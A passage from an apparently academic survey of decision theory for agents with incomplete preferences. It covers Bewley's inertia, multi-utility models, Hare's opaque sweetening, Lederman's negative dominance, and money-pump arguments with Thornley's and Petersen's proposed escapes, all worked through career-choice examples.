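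Bewley's answer depends on what the agent expects. In his first version of inertia, the status quo is the plan she already has, and new offers arrive by surprise. When she refuses the bet on the event, she does not expect to be offered the opposite bet, so her plan is undominated given what she has considered. Bewley thinks that making a false assumption about the future is irrational only if there is good reason to doubt it.

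If she foresees both offers, Bewley's requirement of undominated plans rules out refusing both, because taking both dominates it. But taking both violates inertia. Once she holds the bet on the event, the opposite bet adds 13 − 23p, which is negative if p is 0.6, so accepting it is not an improvement under every probability. The only plan that satisfies inertia at each step is to refuse both. Bewley acknowledged that inertia and undominated choice can conflict, and proved that they are compatible if, among other things, the outcomes of successive offers are independent of each other, which the outcomes of two bets on the same event are not.

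Bewley also constructed a case in which a person does worse by ignoring an unlikely offer. She will have an income of 3 or 5 in the future, and thinks the probability of the lower income is between one sixth and one third. There is a small chance that insurance against the lower income will come on the market before then. If she ignores that chance, borrowing 2 units today is an undominated plan, and if the insurance arrives, she does not prefer buying it to going without. But borrowing slightly more and planning to buy a little insurance if it became available would have had a higher expected utility on every probability in her range, however unlikely the insurance was.

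He defended inertia in such cases on the ground that nobody can plan a whole life in advance. A sensible person makes approximate plans and changes them only when she sees an improvement, which saves her from constantly reconsidering. He called inertia an extra assumption, consistent with rationality but not required by it, and used it to answer the charge that a money pump can exploit people with gaps in their preferences. The two bets show that inertia can block good trades as well as bad ones.

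### Indecision about tastes and about beliefs

The graduate and the investor have gaps in their preferences for different reasons. In *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty*, Ok, Ortoleva and Riella (2012) call these indecisiveness in tastes and indecisiveness in beliefs. In their model of tastes, the agent has one probability distribution and a set of utility functions, whereas in Bewley's model of beliefs it has one utility function and a set of probability distributions. The paper shows that, given independence and continuity, an agent's preferences satisfy a partial form of completeness exactly when one of these two models represents them. Such an agent may be undecided about what it wants or about what is likely, but not both.

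Bewley's investor ranks all options with known probabilities, because the gaps in her ranking come only from events whose probabilities she doesn't know. The graduate can't rank A and B even when she can have either for certain, so learning more probabilities would not help her. But she accepts the investor's bet at 13 to 10 if she thinks the event has a probability of exactly 0.5 and both her utility functions value the stakes in the same way, since the bet is then worth 1.5.

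What an agent should do about a gap in its preferences depends on whether the gap comes from its beliefs or its values. Evidence may close a gap that comes from beliefs. If the investor learns that p is between 0.45 and 0.55, the bet at 13 to 10 is worth at least 0.35, and she prefers it to refusing. The graduate can't learn how to weigh salary against interest from evidence about the world, though experience of work might change her mind.

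Some agents are undecided about both utilities and probabilities. *On the representation of incomplete preferences under uncertainty* (Riella 2015) gives axioms for such agents in terms of weak preference. One complication is that the two kinds of indecision may be connected. Suppose the graduate relies on two advisers and prefers one option to another only when both of them do. A training course leads to the legal career A if a local firm expands, and to the musical career B if it does not. The first adviser thinks the probability of expansion is 0.4 and evaluates careers by u₁, so the course is worth 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 4 = 4.8. The second thinks the probability is 0.6 and uses u₂, so the course is worth 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 6 = 4.8.

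Both advisers therefore prefer a career C, which is worth 5 on each utility function, to the course, and so does she. But recording her probabilities in one set and her utilities in another also allows combinations that neither adviser holds. A probability of 0.6 combined with u₁ makes the course worth 5.2, more than C, so she no longer prefers C. *The shape of incomplete preferences* avoids this by using sets of pairs, each containing a probability distribution and a utility function. In its most general version, an outcome's utility may also depend on the state of the world.

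### Choosing between unranked options

All these models describe preferences exactly, but they do not determine which of two unranked options an agent will take. Bewley pointed out that in his theory, preferences alone are not enough to predict decisions, and two people with identical preferences may make different undominated choices. In his view, a rational person serves the aims she has but need not have an aim behind everything she does. Her choices between unranked options may be erratic or even intransitive without being irrational, because they don't frustrate any goal she is pursuing.

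An agent still has to act, and economists have proposed several rules besides inertia. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler's rule ranks acts by their lowest expected value over the set of probabilities, which gives a complete ranking, and picks the highest. Under this rule, as under inertia, an investor who holds no bet would refuse one at 13 to 10, because the bet's lowest value is −0.8 and refusing is worth 0. If she already holds the bet, she would pay 0.5 to be rid of it under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, since a sure loss of 0.5 is better than −0.8. Under inertia she would keep it, because on some of her probabilities it is worth up to 3.8.

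*Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) combines the two approaches. When all the probabilities agree on which option is better, the agent chooses that option. Otherwise, it compares the options by their lowest expected value. According to the paper, choices made this way may become inconsistent over time if the agent learns part of the truth before it has to act.

In *Incomplete preferences and confidence*, Hill (2016) lets the stakes affect whether an agent has a preference. He imagines an urn of black and white balls in unknown proportions, from which someone has seen fifteen balls drawn with replacement, nine of them black. She may be willing to bet on black when she would win $15 or lose $10, yet be unable to decide when she would win $1.5 million or lose $1 million. Bewley's model cannot represent her preferences, because both bets have a positive expected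 value exactly when the probability of black is above 0.4. If every probability in her set favours the small bet, every one also favours the large bet. This follows from the independence axiom, which Hill weakens. He lets her set of probabilities grow with the stakes, so that she has a preference only when she is confident enough in the beliefs behind it.

Hill's approach also requires weakening transitivity. In a series of bets that runs from the small one to the large one in equal steps, she may prefer the first to not betting, and each bet to the one before it, yet have no preference between the last and not betting. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) also allows violations of both completeness and transitivity, by modelling the agent as several selves, each with its own set of beliefs. These models fit some hesitations better than Bewley's, but they weaken transitivity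 as well as completeness.

When the person in Hill's example has to decide, she can either be cautious and use only the beliefs she holds with enough confidence for the stakes, or use all her beliefs, including her hunches. A government that bases its climate policy only on scientific certainties does the first, and an entrepreneur who follows her gut does the second. Either procedure produces a choice, but neither follows from the incomplete preferences themselves.

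### Parity and incomparability in the models

The models also do not settle Raz's dispute with Chang, because they represent two careers that are on a par in the same way as two careers that cannot be compared at all. For the graduate, u₁ and u₂ are two reasonable ways of balancing salary against interest. On Rabinowicz's analysis the careers would then be on a par, because the graduate may reasonably prefer either. Suppose instead that u₁ is your well-being and u₂ is mine, as in Chang's example of incomparability. If A leaves you with 6 units and me with 4, and B leaves you with 4 and me with 6, the table has the same entries and gives the same ordering of the options.

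The two cases differ in how the ordering relates to the features of the options. The graduate prefers A++ to B, even though A++ offers less interesting work, because the extra salary makes up for it on both her functions. In the other case, no gain for you can make up for a loss to me. A theorist who knows the salary and interest scores can see this difference, but one who knows only the preferences cannot, because Dubra and colleagues' theorem recovers a set of functions from the preferences but not what those functions measure. Gustafsson and others who hold that parity is an attitude of its own would therefore have to add it to the model separately and say what an agent that holds two options on a par does differently from one that merely leaves them unranked.

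## Choosing under risk when outcomes are unranked

The graduate who leaves a legal career, A, and a musical career, B, unranked may have to choose between a chance of one and a chance of the other, rather than between the careers themselves. Because she hasn't ranked the careers, it is unclear how she should rank the chances. In *Take the sugar* (2010), the philosopher Caspar Hare showed that two natural ways of ranking such chances conflict.

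Suppose a recruiter tosses a fair coin and puts one contract in each of two sealed boxes. If the coin lands heads, the sweetened box gets A+, the slightly better legal career, and the plain box gets B. If it lands tails, the sweetened box gets B+, a musical career one point better than B on both salary and interest, and the plain box gets A. The graduate knows the procedure but not how the coin landed. The table gives each career's value on her two utility functions, u₁ and u₂.

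| Box | Heads | Tails | Average on u₁ | Average on u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweetened | A+ (7, 5) | B+ (5, 7) | 6 | 6 |
| Plain | B (4, 6) | A (6, 4) | 5 | 5 |

Both functions favour the sweetened box, so if a set of utilities represents her preferences, she prefers that box. But if the coin landed heads, she is choosing between A+ and B, and if it landed tails, between B+ and A. She leaves both pairs unranked. So before opening either box, she can be certain that she does not prefer the contract in the sweetened box to the one in the plain box.

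### Judging by the lottery

On the lottery view, an agent should rank gambles by the chances they give of each prize, and should not care which state of the world brings which prize. Hare supported this view with a third box, which swaps the sweetened box's prizes for heads and tails. It holds B+ if the coin landed heads and A+ if it landed tails, so it is better than the plain box either way, and the graduate should prefer it to the plain box. It also offers the same prizes as the sweetened box with the same chances. If she is indifferent between the third box and the sweetened one, transitivity requires her to prefer the sweetened box to the plain one.

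In *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017), Ralf Bader defends the same verdict without using utilities, by appealing to stochastic dominance. One gamble stochastically dominates another if we can match their chances so that the first gamble's prize is at least as preferred in every match and strictly preferred in some. Here A+ matches A, and B+ matches B.

The usual definition of dominance instead compares, for each prize, the two gambles' chances of giving something at least as good. Lederman reports Jeffrey Russell's objection to it. Suppose the first gamble has a slightly more than two-thirds chance of giving a prize worth 2 on both functions, and otherwise gives a prize worth 0 on both. The second gives equal chances of prizes worth (2, 2), (2, 0) and (0, 2). On the usual definition the first gamble dominates, although one of its prizes is worse than every prize in the second.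 The definition that matches chances avoids this result.

### Judging state by state

On the state-by-state view, an agent may take any option whose prize is not worse than the alternative's in any state, so the graduate may take the plain box. In 2014, Adam Bales, Daniel Cohen and Toby Handfield defended a principle of this kind, which they called Competitiveness, and Miriam Schoenfield defended another. For an agent with complete preferences, the view is uncontroversial, because a prize that is not worse is at least as good.

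Schoenfield argued that the graduate knows the sweetened box will not bring her anything better, so a theory that forbids the plain box imposes "requirements that transcend what we actually care about: the achievement of value" (quoted in Lederman 2024, *Of marbles and matchsticks*). She called this an expected-value fetish. Bader replied that stochastic dominance requires the same choice without referring to expected value. That answers the charge of a fetish, but Schoenfield can still ask what the graduate gains by obeying the requirement.

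Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, answer by looking at the two considerations behind the graduate's preferences, salary and interest. If the coin landed heads, the sweetened box is 5 points better for salary and 3 points worse for interest. If it landed tails, it is 3 points worse for salary and 5 points better for interest. Averaged over the two states, it is a point better on each, so she has a reason to take it even though she does not rank the boxes overall in either state.

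One of Hare's arguments for the state-by-state view appeals to deference. If the graduate knew how the coin had landed, she would not prefer the sweetened box, and it seems permissible to share the attitude of a better-informed version of oneself. Francis and Gustafsson object that the same reasoning leads to a wrong conclusion in another case. Suppose one box holds A+ on heads and A on tails, and another holds A on heads and A+ on tails. The graduate knows that with full information she would not be indifferent between them, but she should be indifferent now. A defender could restrict deference to cases where the informed person would lack a preference, but would then have to explain why deference is appropriate only there.

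Hare worked out, but ultimately rejected, a theory that evaluates options state by state. The agent may use a different utility function from its set in each state, and an option is permitted if some such assignment gives it the highest expected value. If the graduate uses u₂ for heads and u₁ for tails, the plain box is worth 6 in both states and the sweetened box 5, so she may take the plain one. But the theory also permits her to refuse favourable bets in which nothing is hard to compare. Suppose a coin toss will raise her salary score by 2 on heads, lower it by 1 on tails, and leave her interest score unchanged. On average her salary score rises by half a point. With u₂ for heads and u₁ for tails, however, the bet is worth ½ × 0.5 − ½ × 0.75 = −0.125, so she may refuse it. Lederman shows that someone who refuses all trade-offs between marbles and matchsticks could even refuse a fair coin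 toss that would gain them a hundred matchsticks or lose them one.

He also objects to the state-by-state view on grounds that do not depend on Hare's theory. In a version of the objection adapted to the graduate, she chooses between two changes to her job. One lowers her salary score by 4 on heads and raises it by 4 on tails. The other lowers her interest score by 2 on heads and raises it by 4 on tails. On average, the first leaves her salary score unchanged and the second raises her interest score by 1, so if she values each score in proportion and is neutral about risk, she should prefer the change to interest. But u₁ and u₂ rank the two outcomes differently in each state, so the state-by-state view permits her to choose the change to salary.

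The lottery view has awkward results too. Ryan Doody proves in *Hard Choices Made Harder* that no decision theory for agents who leave outcomes unranked can meet a handful of independently plausible constraints, and he has argued that the lottery view conflicts with a principle he calls Never Better, Likely Worse. The principle permits an agent to turn down an option that is better in no state and worse in states with a combined probability above one half. For example, let A₁ to A₄ be legal careers, each with a slightly higher salary than the last and all unranked against B and B+, and suppose a draw from five numbered tickets determines the prize.

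| Option | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 | Ticket 3 | Ticket 4 | Ticket 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | A₁ | A₂ | A₃ | A₄ | B |
| Y | B+ | A₁ | A₂ | A₃ | A₄ |

Y is worse than X on tickets 2, 3 and 4, and not better on tickets 1 and 5. But Y offers the same prizes as X, except with B+ in place of B, so the lottery view requires the graduate to prefer Y. A defender of the view can reply that counting tickets ignores how large the differences are. Y's small losses on three tickets come with a large gain in interest on ticket 1 and a large gain in salary on ticket 5.

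Francis and Gustafsson show that an agent's preferences can form a cycle if it prefers any option that is better in some state and worse in none, treating states where the outcomes are unranked as neutral. Such a cycle can arise with three equally likely states.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | A+ | B | A |
| G₂ | A | A+ | B |
| G₃ | B | A | A+ |

G₁ beats G₂ in state 1, G₂ beats G₃ in state 2, G₃ beats G₁ in state 3, and all the other comparisons within states are unranked. If the agent preferred one gamble to another whenever it was better in one state and unranked in the rest, it would prefer G₁ to G₂, G₂ to G₃ and G₃ to G₁, which is a cycle. The state-by-state view avoids the cycle because it only permits these choices and does not require the preferences. Francis and Gustafsson reply that the reasons offered for the permission seem equally to be reasons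 for the preference.

They also argue directly for the lottery view. Call an agent coin-flip indifferent between two outcomes if it does not care which of them comes with heads and which with tails. Suppose the graduate is coin-flip indifferent between X and Y, and between Y and Z, and consider four gambles over three equally likely states:

(X, Z, Y) → (Y, Z, X) → (Z, Y, X) → (Z, X, Y).

Each step swaps two prizes between which she is coin-flip indifferent and leaves the prize in the remaining state unchanged. Savage's sure-thing principle lets her ignore a state in which two gambles give the same prize, so she is indifferent between the gambles before and after each step. By transitivity, she is indifferent between the first gamble and the last. These differ only in that X and Z are swapped, so she is coin-flip indifferent between X and Z too.

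Now let X be the legal career, Z the musical career, and Y a dismal job that is worse than both in every respect. Either career is easy to compare with the dismal job, so in a coin flip between a career and that job, she should not care which side brings which. She must then be coin-flip indifferent between law and music, and so should take the sweetened box. Anyone who holds that the plain box is permissible must reject transitivity, the sure-thing principle or the use of chances even where every prize is easy to compare. Giving up any of these seems to me worse than accepting that she should take the sweetened box, though the sure-thing principle is less secure once an agent has gaps in its preferences.

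### Preferring a gamble but none of its prizes

Lederman's own problem arises even for someone who accepts the lottery view. Suppose a stricter graduate refuses all trade-offs between salary and interest. She prefers one career to another only if it scores higher on one and at least as high on the other. Her two utility functions are the two scores. She can take a job that scores 4 on each, or toss a coin between a job that scores 10 for salary and 0 for interest and one with those scores reversed.

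| Option | Salary | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| Well-paid, dull job | 10 | 0 |
| Unpaid, fascinating job | 0 | 10 |
| Coin toss between them | 5 | 5 |
| Sure job | 4 | 4 |

She prefers neither the dull job nor the fascinating one to the sure job. But the set-of-utilities model implies that she prefers the coin toss to the sure job, because the toss has a higher expected value on both functions. The result does not depend on her refusing all trade-offs. The original graduate prefers neither A nor B to a sure job worth 4.5 on both her functions, but she prefers a coin toss between A and B, which is worth 5 on both, to that job.

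The graduate violates what Lederman calls negative dominance, the principle that an agent who prefers one gamble to another should prefer at least one prize of the first to at least one prize of the second. She will end up with one of the prizes, not with their average, and if she neither likes nor dislikes gambling itself, it is hard to see what else could explain her preference. Her choices also look odd. Offered all three jobs at once, she might reasonably take any of them, but if that offer were replaced by a choice between the sure job and a coin toss over the other two, her preference would require her to toss the coin.

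Hare's arguments for taking the sweetened box do not settle this case, because swapping heads and tails does not produce a coin toss that beats the sure job in either state. Negative dominance is compatible with taking the sweetened box, because one of its prizes, A+, is better than A, one of the plain box's prizes. Someone who takes the sweetened box can therefore accept or reject negative dominance. On the state-by-state view, the graduate may keep the sure job, since the toss does not bring a better job in either state.

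Lederman derives the preference without averaging over prizes that involve a trade-off. This avoids the obvious objection that averaging is to blame, since a coin toss between a job that scores 10 on everything and one that scores 0 on everything also averages 5 and 5, though the two tosses are plainly different. His character Mira collects marbles and matchsticks, values each kind in proportion to its number, and is neutral about risk. She would neither accept nor refuse with any conviction an offer of four matchsticks for two marbles, or of four marbles for two matchsticks. Lederman's example compares two games with a four-sided die.

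| Roll | Basic game | Improved game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | gain 4 matchsticks | gain 4 matchsticks |
| 2 | lose 4 matchsticks | lose 4 matchsticks, gain 4 marbles |
| 3 | gain 4 marbles | gain 4 marbles |
| 4 | lose 4 marbles | lose 4 marbles, gain 4 matchsticks |

1. Mira is indifferent between not playing and an even chance of gaining or losing four matchsticks, and the same goes for marbles. By independence, she is indifferent between not playing and the basic game, which mixes these two bets.
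2. The improved game adds something to two of the rolls and takes nothing away, so she prefers it to not playing.
3. In the improved game, rolls 2 and 3 both bring four marbles and differ only in matchsticks. An even chance of the two is worth the same to her as gaining four marbles and losing two matchsticks. Rolls 1 and 4 are likewise worth the same as gaining four matchsticks and losing two marbles.
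4. By independence, she is indifferent between the improved game and a coin toss between those two trades. So she prefers the coin toss to not playing, although she prefers neither trade.

This argument only averages over one kind of object at a time. She need not value marbles in exact proportion to their number or be neutral about risk. Lederman proves a similar result for agents who care less about each extra marble or dislike risk, as long as each gamble over a single kind of object is worth the same to them as some sure amount of that object.

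### The ways out and their costs

One response is to give up independence. Lederman constructs a theory in which an agent values a gamble at its average only if all its prizes are ranked against one another, and he proves that this is consistent with both stochastic dominance and negative dominance. An agent that follows it takes the sugar but need not prefer the coin toss to the sure job. However, the agent must reject one of two plausible judgements about Mira. The first is that if she finds each of two bets exactly as good as not playing, she also finds a mix of them exactly as good as not playing. The second is that she is indifferent between the improved game and the toss between the two trades.

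People who reject independence usually do so to allow for caution about risk, but that reason does not apply to Mira, who is neutral about risk. Chambers and colleagues doubt independence on more general grounds, because the standard arguments for it assume that an agent can rank every compound gamble a theorist might construct, and an agent with gaps in its preferences cannot. This weakens the case for independence but does not explain why independence should fail where Lederman's theory requires it to.

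Another way to keep negative dominance, and independence with it, is to rank far fewer gambles. Lederman considers an agent that prefers one gamble to another only if every utility function that increases with both scores ranks them that way. One such function gives 1 to any job that scores at least 4 for both salary and interest, and 0 to any other job, so it ranks the sure job above the coin toss. But this agent leaves some gambles unranked even when only salary varies. It would not prefer an even chance of a salary score of 10 or 0 to a certain score of 0.1, because some increasing function depends only on whether the score reaches 0.1.

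Those who keep independence and accept the result have to explain how an agent can reasonably prefer one option to another without preferring any possible outcome of the first to any possible outcome of the second. Francis and Gustafsson compare a job that pays $160,000 a year with 35 days of holiday to a coin toss between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. The toss averages $150,000 and 30 days, so someone who values money and holidays in proportion to their amounts would presumably prefer the sure package. She might do so without preferring it to either of the packages in the toss. Francis and Gustafsson think that negative dominance gives too much importance to overall rankings and too little to the money and holidays that the rankings reflect.

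They find the same pattern in population ethics. Suppose two possible populations both have a better quality of life than a third. One is much smaller than the third, and the other is larger by the same number. The differences in size may leave each unranked against the third. But a coin toss between them has the same expected size as the third population and guarantees a better quality of life, so it seems better than the third.

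Lederman is not fully convinced by this kind of answer, because it requires people with gaps to value a feature of the whole gamble that none of its prizes has. He thinks the requirement makes more sense if the gap is a case of vagueness. Suppose it is indeterminate how much weight, w, salary deserves, with interest getting the rest. The dull job is then worth 10w, the fascinating one 10(1 − w) and the sure job 4. The coin toss is worth 5 whatever w is, and at least one of its prizes is always worth 5 or more. So the toss is definitely better than the sure job, and definitely at least one of its prizes is too, but neither prize is definitely better. Only someone who thinks that a complete ranking lies behind the apparent gap can give this explanation.

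The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a rule that would make the preference for the toss less strange. It permits an option only if the option is best on at least one way of weighing the values. The sure job meets this condition when compared with either of the other jobs alone, but not when all three are available, because on every weighing one of the others is better. The rule would therefore not permit the graduate to choose the sure job from all three, so it is unsurprising that she must prefer the toss. Lederman objects that if she may choose the sure job over either alternative alone, it is hard to see why having both available should rule it out.

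The last response is to accept completeness. An agent with a single weighting of salary and interest prefers at least one of the toss's prizes to the sure job, so the conflict does not arise. Lederman thinks this counts somewhat, but not strongly, in favour of completeness. If Mira knows that neither trade is better than what she has, and nothing else is at stake, he sees no reason we could give her to form a preference. He suspects that rankings of gambles may not follow tidy principles even where rankings of outcomes do. For example, it is easy to say which of two bundles of dollar bills is worth more, but much harder to say which of two casino bets is, and this difficulty does not cast doubt on the ranking of the bundles. His reply makes it less worrying that an agent with incomplete preferences has no systematic theory of gambles, but it doesn't help the agent choose between them.

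### What an agent with gaps has to settle

An agent that satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms never has to choose between these principles. If it does not prefer the sweetened box's prize in either state, the plain box's prize is at least as good in both, so the lottery view and the state-by-state view agree. If it does not prefer any of a gamble's prizes to a sure thing, it does not prefer the gamble either.

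An agent that leaves some prizes unranked must settle whether it matters which state brings which prize, and whether it can prefer a gamble to an alternative without preferring any of the gamble's prizes to that alternative. Its ranking of the prizes does not answer either question, so two agents that leave the same careers unranked may choose different boxes or disagree about the coin toss. Adopting a set of utilities settles both questions, because the agent then ignores which state brings which prize and sometimes prefers a gamble to a sure thing that it cannot rank against any of the gamble's prizes. It therefore leaves fewer gambles unranked than its ranking of the prizes would suggest. For example, the stricter graduate cannot rank the dull job or the fascinating one against any sure job that scores more than 0 and less than 10 on both counts, but she prefers a coin toss between them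 to every sure job that scores below 5 on both.

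## Choosing over time: the money pump against incomplete preferences

The graduate who leaves a legal career, A, and a musical career, B, unranked may take either if she chooses only once. If she chooses several times, she can end up worse off than she started even though each choice is acceptable by itself. Suppose she holds a contract for A, and an agency offers to swap it for B. If she accepts, the agency will offer to swap B for A−, the same legal career at a slightly lower salary. She knows about both offers from the start.

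```
node 1 --- swap A for B ---> node 2 --- swap B for A− ---> ends with A−
   |                            |
   +--- keep A                  +--- keep B
```

The table gives the value of each career on her two utility functions, including two worse versions that come in later.

| Career | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 |
| A− | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| A−− | 5 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 6 |
| B− | 3.5 | 5.5 |

At node 1 she does not prefer A to B, so she may swap A for B. At node 2 she does not prefer B to A−, so she may swap B for A−. She then has A−, although she could have kept A, which she prefers. If she were indifferent between A and B, she would prefer B to A− and refuse the second swap, so the problem arises only if she has a preferential gap between A and B.

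Ruth Chang suggested this tree in 1997, and Gustafsson develops it in *Money-Pump Arguments*. He calls it the Single-Souring Money Pump. A souring is a version of an option that is worse in one respect and otherwise the same.

### A loss that is permitted but not forced

Cyclic preferences lead to a more serious loss. Gustafsson's academic of 1955 has such a cycle among full, associate and assistant professorships. In the simplest money pump, the dean charges him $20 for each swap he wants, and after three swaps he is back at his first offer, $60 poorer. An academic who knows that exactly three offers are coming can avoid this by stopping after the first swap. Gustafsson therefore describes a pump that also works on people who look ahead. The academic holds the full professorship, and the dean first offers to let him pay a fee to keep it and end the meeting. If he refuses, the dean offers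 to swap it for the associate professorship, and if he refuses again, for the assistant one. The academic reasons backwards from the last offer.

1. He would accept the last offer, because he prefers the assistant professorship to the full one.
2. Refusing the second offer would therefore bring him the assistant professorship. He prefers the associate one, so he would accept the second offer.
3. Refusing the first offer would therefore bring him the associate professorship. He prefers the full one even after paying the fee, so he pays.

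He could have kept the full professorship without paying by refusing all three offers, but his preferences required him to pay. Gustafsson calls a pump "forcing" if the agent is rationally required to go along with it at every step. The graduate's pump is non-forcing, because she acts against none of her preferences if she keeps A at node 1 or B at node 2. It also doesn't guarantee the agency a profit, since she may trade A for B and stop there.

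### Gustafsson's argument for precaution

Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to pay knowingly for something you could have kept for free, even if nothing forced you to. He uses this to argue that the graduate should not make the first swap.

1. If she makes both swaps, her sequence of choices is irrational.
2. If a person's beliefs and preferences are rational, an irrational sequence must include at least one irrational choice.
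3. Taking A− at node 2 is not irrational. Only the options still open to her should matter there, and she does not prefer B to A−. Gustafsson calls this principle Decision-Tree Separability.
4. So if she makes both swaps, the irrational choice is the first.
5. Whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what the person will in fact do later. So the first swap is irrational even if she would go on to keep B.

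He adds that if she ends up with A−, she should regret the first swap, since that is when she gave up something she prefers to A−.

An agent that takes this precaution keeps A and escapes the pump. But Gustafsson uses the same caution to build a forcing pump. He assumes that if a gap remains when one option is made slightly worse, it also remains when the other is made slightly worse instead, as the graduate's does. The graduate starts with A, and the agency makes her up to four offers, each made only if she refuses the one before.

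| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses | What caution requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A− | offer 2 | accept |
| 2 | A−− | offer 3 | either |
| 3 | B | offer 4 | accept |
| 4 | B− | keeps A | either |

At offer 4 she has a gap between B− and A, so she might take either. If she refuses offer 3, she could end up with B−, which is worse than B, and could not get anything she prefers to B. So she should accept B. Offer 2 is then a choice between A−− and B, and she might take either. If she refuses offer 1, she could end up with A−−, which is worse than A−, and could not get anything she prefers to A−. So she should accept offer 1. She ends up with A−, although she could have kept A by refusing every offer.

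One objection is that she may know how she breaks ties. If she always chooses music when she has no preference, the first swap in the original tree gives her B instead of A, and she is free to choose B. Gustafsson replies that his argument makes no assumption about her beliefs. He also says that a tie-breaking rule would block the argument only if violating the rule at node 2 were irrational, which would contradict Decision-Tree Separability. But it seems odd to call the first swap irrational when she has good reason to expect that she will keep B. If she surprises herself and takes A−, it might be better to say that she made a reasonable but mistaken prediction. Anyone who says this must reject either the claim that knowingly making both swaps is always irrational or the claim that an irrational sequence must include an irrational choice.

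Another objection is that the graduate may take her earlier choice into account at node 2. Gustafsson rules this out because A is no longer available, so having given it up is a sunk cost. He argues that only the comparison between B and A− matters now, and her past does not change it. But the usual reason to ignore sunk costs is that counting them leads people to choose something they like less, such as sitting through a bad film because they paid for the ticket. The graduate has a gap between B and A−, so she can let her earlier choice decide without choosing something she likes less.

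John Broome held in 2000 that a person may change course in such a sequence by repudiating her earlier choice. On this view, the graduate could return to law at a lower salary if she repudiated her decision to leave. That would explain why someone who returns to an old career on worse terms need not seem irrational, although she does worse than if she had never left. But it does not protect her from the money pump, since she could repudiate her choice every time the agency called.

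### Never taking less than one turned down

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes a policy that does protect her: she never chooses an option that she strictly disprefers to one she has turned down. If she swaps A for B, she then refuses to swap B for A−, because she prefers A to A−. Thornley proves that the policy never makes her act against a strict preference, assuming that her strict preferences are transitive, that she knows in advance what she will be offered, and that she can use backward induction, which means predicting her later choices and taking them into account now.

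1. Suppose she can keep A or move on to a choice between two options, X and Y. If she moves on, at least one of them is not worse than A by her own preferences, since otherwise she would have foreseen the loss and kept A.
2. Suppose the policy now makes her act against a preference. It must forbid one option, say X, because she prefers A to X, and so require Y, although she prefers X to Y.
3. By transitivity, she prefers A to Y as well.
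4. Both options are then worse than A, which contradicts step 1.

The same reasoning works in any finite tree if her strict preferences are transitive, because the tree then has at least one outcome to which she prefers no other. If she heads for such an outcome, nothing she passes on the way is better, so the policy never requires her to abandon it.

The proof needs transitivity. Suppose she preferred A to X and X to Y, but had a gap between A and Y. She could pass up A in the hope of Y, and the policy would then forbid X and make her take Y, although she prefers X.

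The assumption of foresight is harder to meet. Suppose she gives up A for B, the orchestra unexpectedly closes, and she can now choose only between A− and a dismal job that is worse still. The policy forbids both, so she has to break it, and it would be absurd to hesitate over A− because she once turned down A. A sensible version of the policy would apply only when she could still have something no worse than what she gave up. She has done nothing wrong if she ends up with A−, since she didn't know the orchestra would close when she gave up A.

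Thornley's policy also works in a tree where precaution fails, which Gustafsson calls the Dual-Souring Money Pump. Both branches from node 1 lead to a choice in which the agent may take something worse than it could have had. If one branch leads to a choice between B and A−, and the other to a choice between A and B−, a cautious graduate has no safe branch. With Thornley's policy, she takes B on the first branch and A on the second.

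Gustafsson rejects the idea that people with cyclic preferences can escape money pumps by resolving to stick to a plan. To keep his full professorship without paying, the academic would have to refuse an assistant professorship that he prefers, and it is fair to ask why he would keep to a plan he no longer wants to follow. The graduate, however, only has to choose one of two options that she is already free to choose. Her policy does violate Decision-Tree Separability, because someone who had never held A could take A− at node 2 and she could not. But if her strict preferences are transitive and she foresees her options, the violation never leaves her with an option she likes less than one she could have had.

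### A general rule for choosing plans

The economic theorist Sami Petersen gives a more general version in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023; see also his forthcoming *Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom*). He starts from Strong Maximality, a rule for single choices that Richard Bradley proposed in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). An agent using this rule discards any option if it strictly prefers another, then discards any remaining option that it finds exactly as good as a discarded one. The rule does not require transitive preferences, only the weaker condition on cycles that van Hees and colleagues apply to small improvements.

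Petersen extends the rule to plans and calls it Dynamic Strong Maximality. The agent may choose any plan that is still acceptable, unless it was strictly worse than another plan at an earlier point. At the start of the graduate's tree, the plan to end with A− is worse than the plan to keep A, so she discards it and may either keep A or swap for B. If she swaps, both B and A− are acceptable at node 2, but she remembers that the plan to take A− was worse than the plan to keep A, so she keeps B.

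Petersen distinguishes two standards. An agent is unexploitable if no forcing money pump works on it, and opportunistic if it also never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences permit this. Agents that satisfy the condition on cycles and use Strong Maximality are unexploitable when the outcomes are certain, even if they consider each choice in isolation. Being opportunistic also requires planning, and he considers three ways to plan.

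- A naive agent picks an acceptable plan and starts on it, without asking whether it will later want to continue. With Dynamic Strong Maximality, it can reach every outcome that the single-choice rule would allow from the whole tree, and no others. This extends to trees with chance events, as long as the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.
- A sophisticated agent uses backward induction. If it uses only Strong Maximality, it may fail to be opportunistic, but with the dynamic rule it succeeds, even when the probability of an event does depend on its later plans.
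- A resolute agent picks a plan at the start and follows it whatever happens, so it is opportunistic by construction.

The proofs assume that the agent has exact probabilities, so they apply to the graduate but not to Bewley's investor. In *Pick the sugar*, Seamus Bradley also defends agents with incomplete preferences, using a choice between a scuba-diving holiday and a safari. Bradley concludes that such agents can be rational over a sequence of choices, and that what a person may rationally choose depends on her preferences in a subtler way than theorists usually assume.

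### Whether the gaps close in effect

An agent that follows such a policy may start to behave as if it had complete preferences. One critic of Thornley's proposal remarked that, from the outside, the agent seems to assign equal value to the options it chose between first. If it runs for long enough, it will already have faced most of the choices anyone could offer it.

Suppose the graduate swaps A for B and later swaps back. She has now turned down both careers, so she will refuse A− and B−, as she would if she were indifferent between A and B. An observer who offered her only worsened options therefore couldn't tell that she leaves A and B unranked. A small improvement can reveal this, because if she holds B and the agency offers her A+, she may refuse, whereas she would accept if she were indifferent. The policy stops her from taking anything worse than what she has turned down, but it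 does not make her accept anything.

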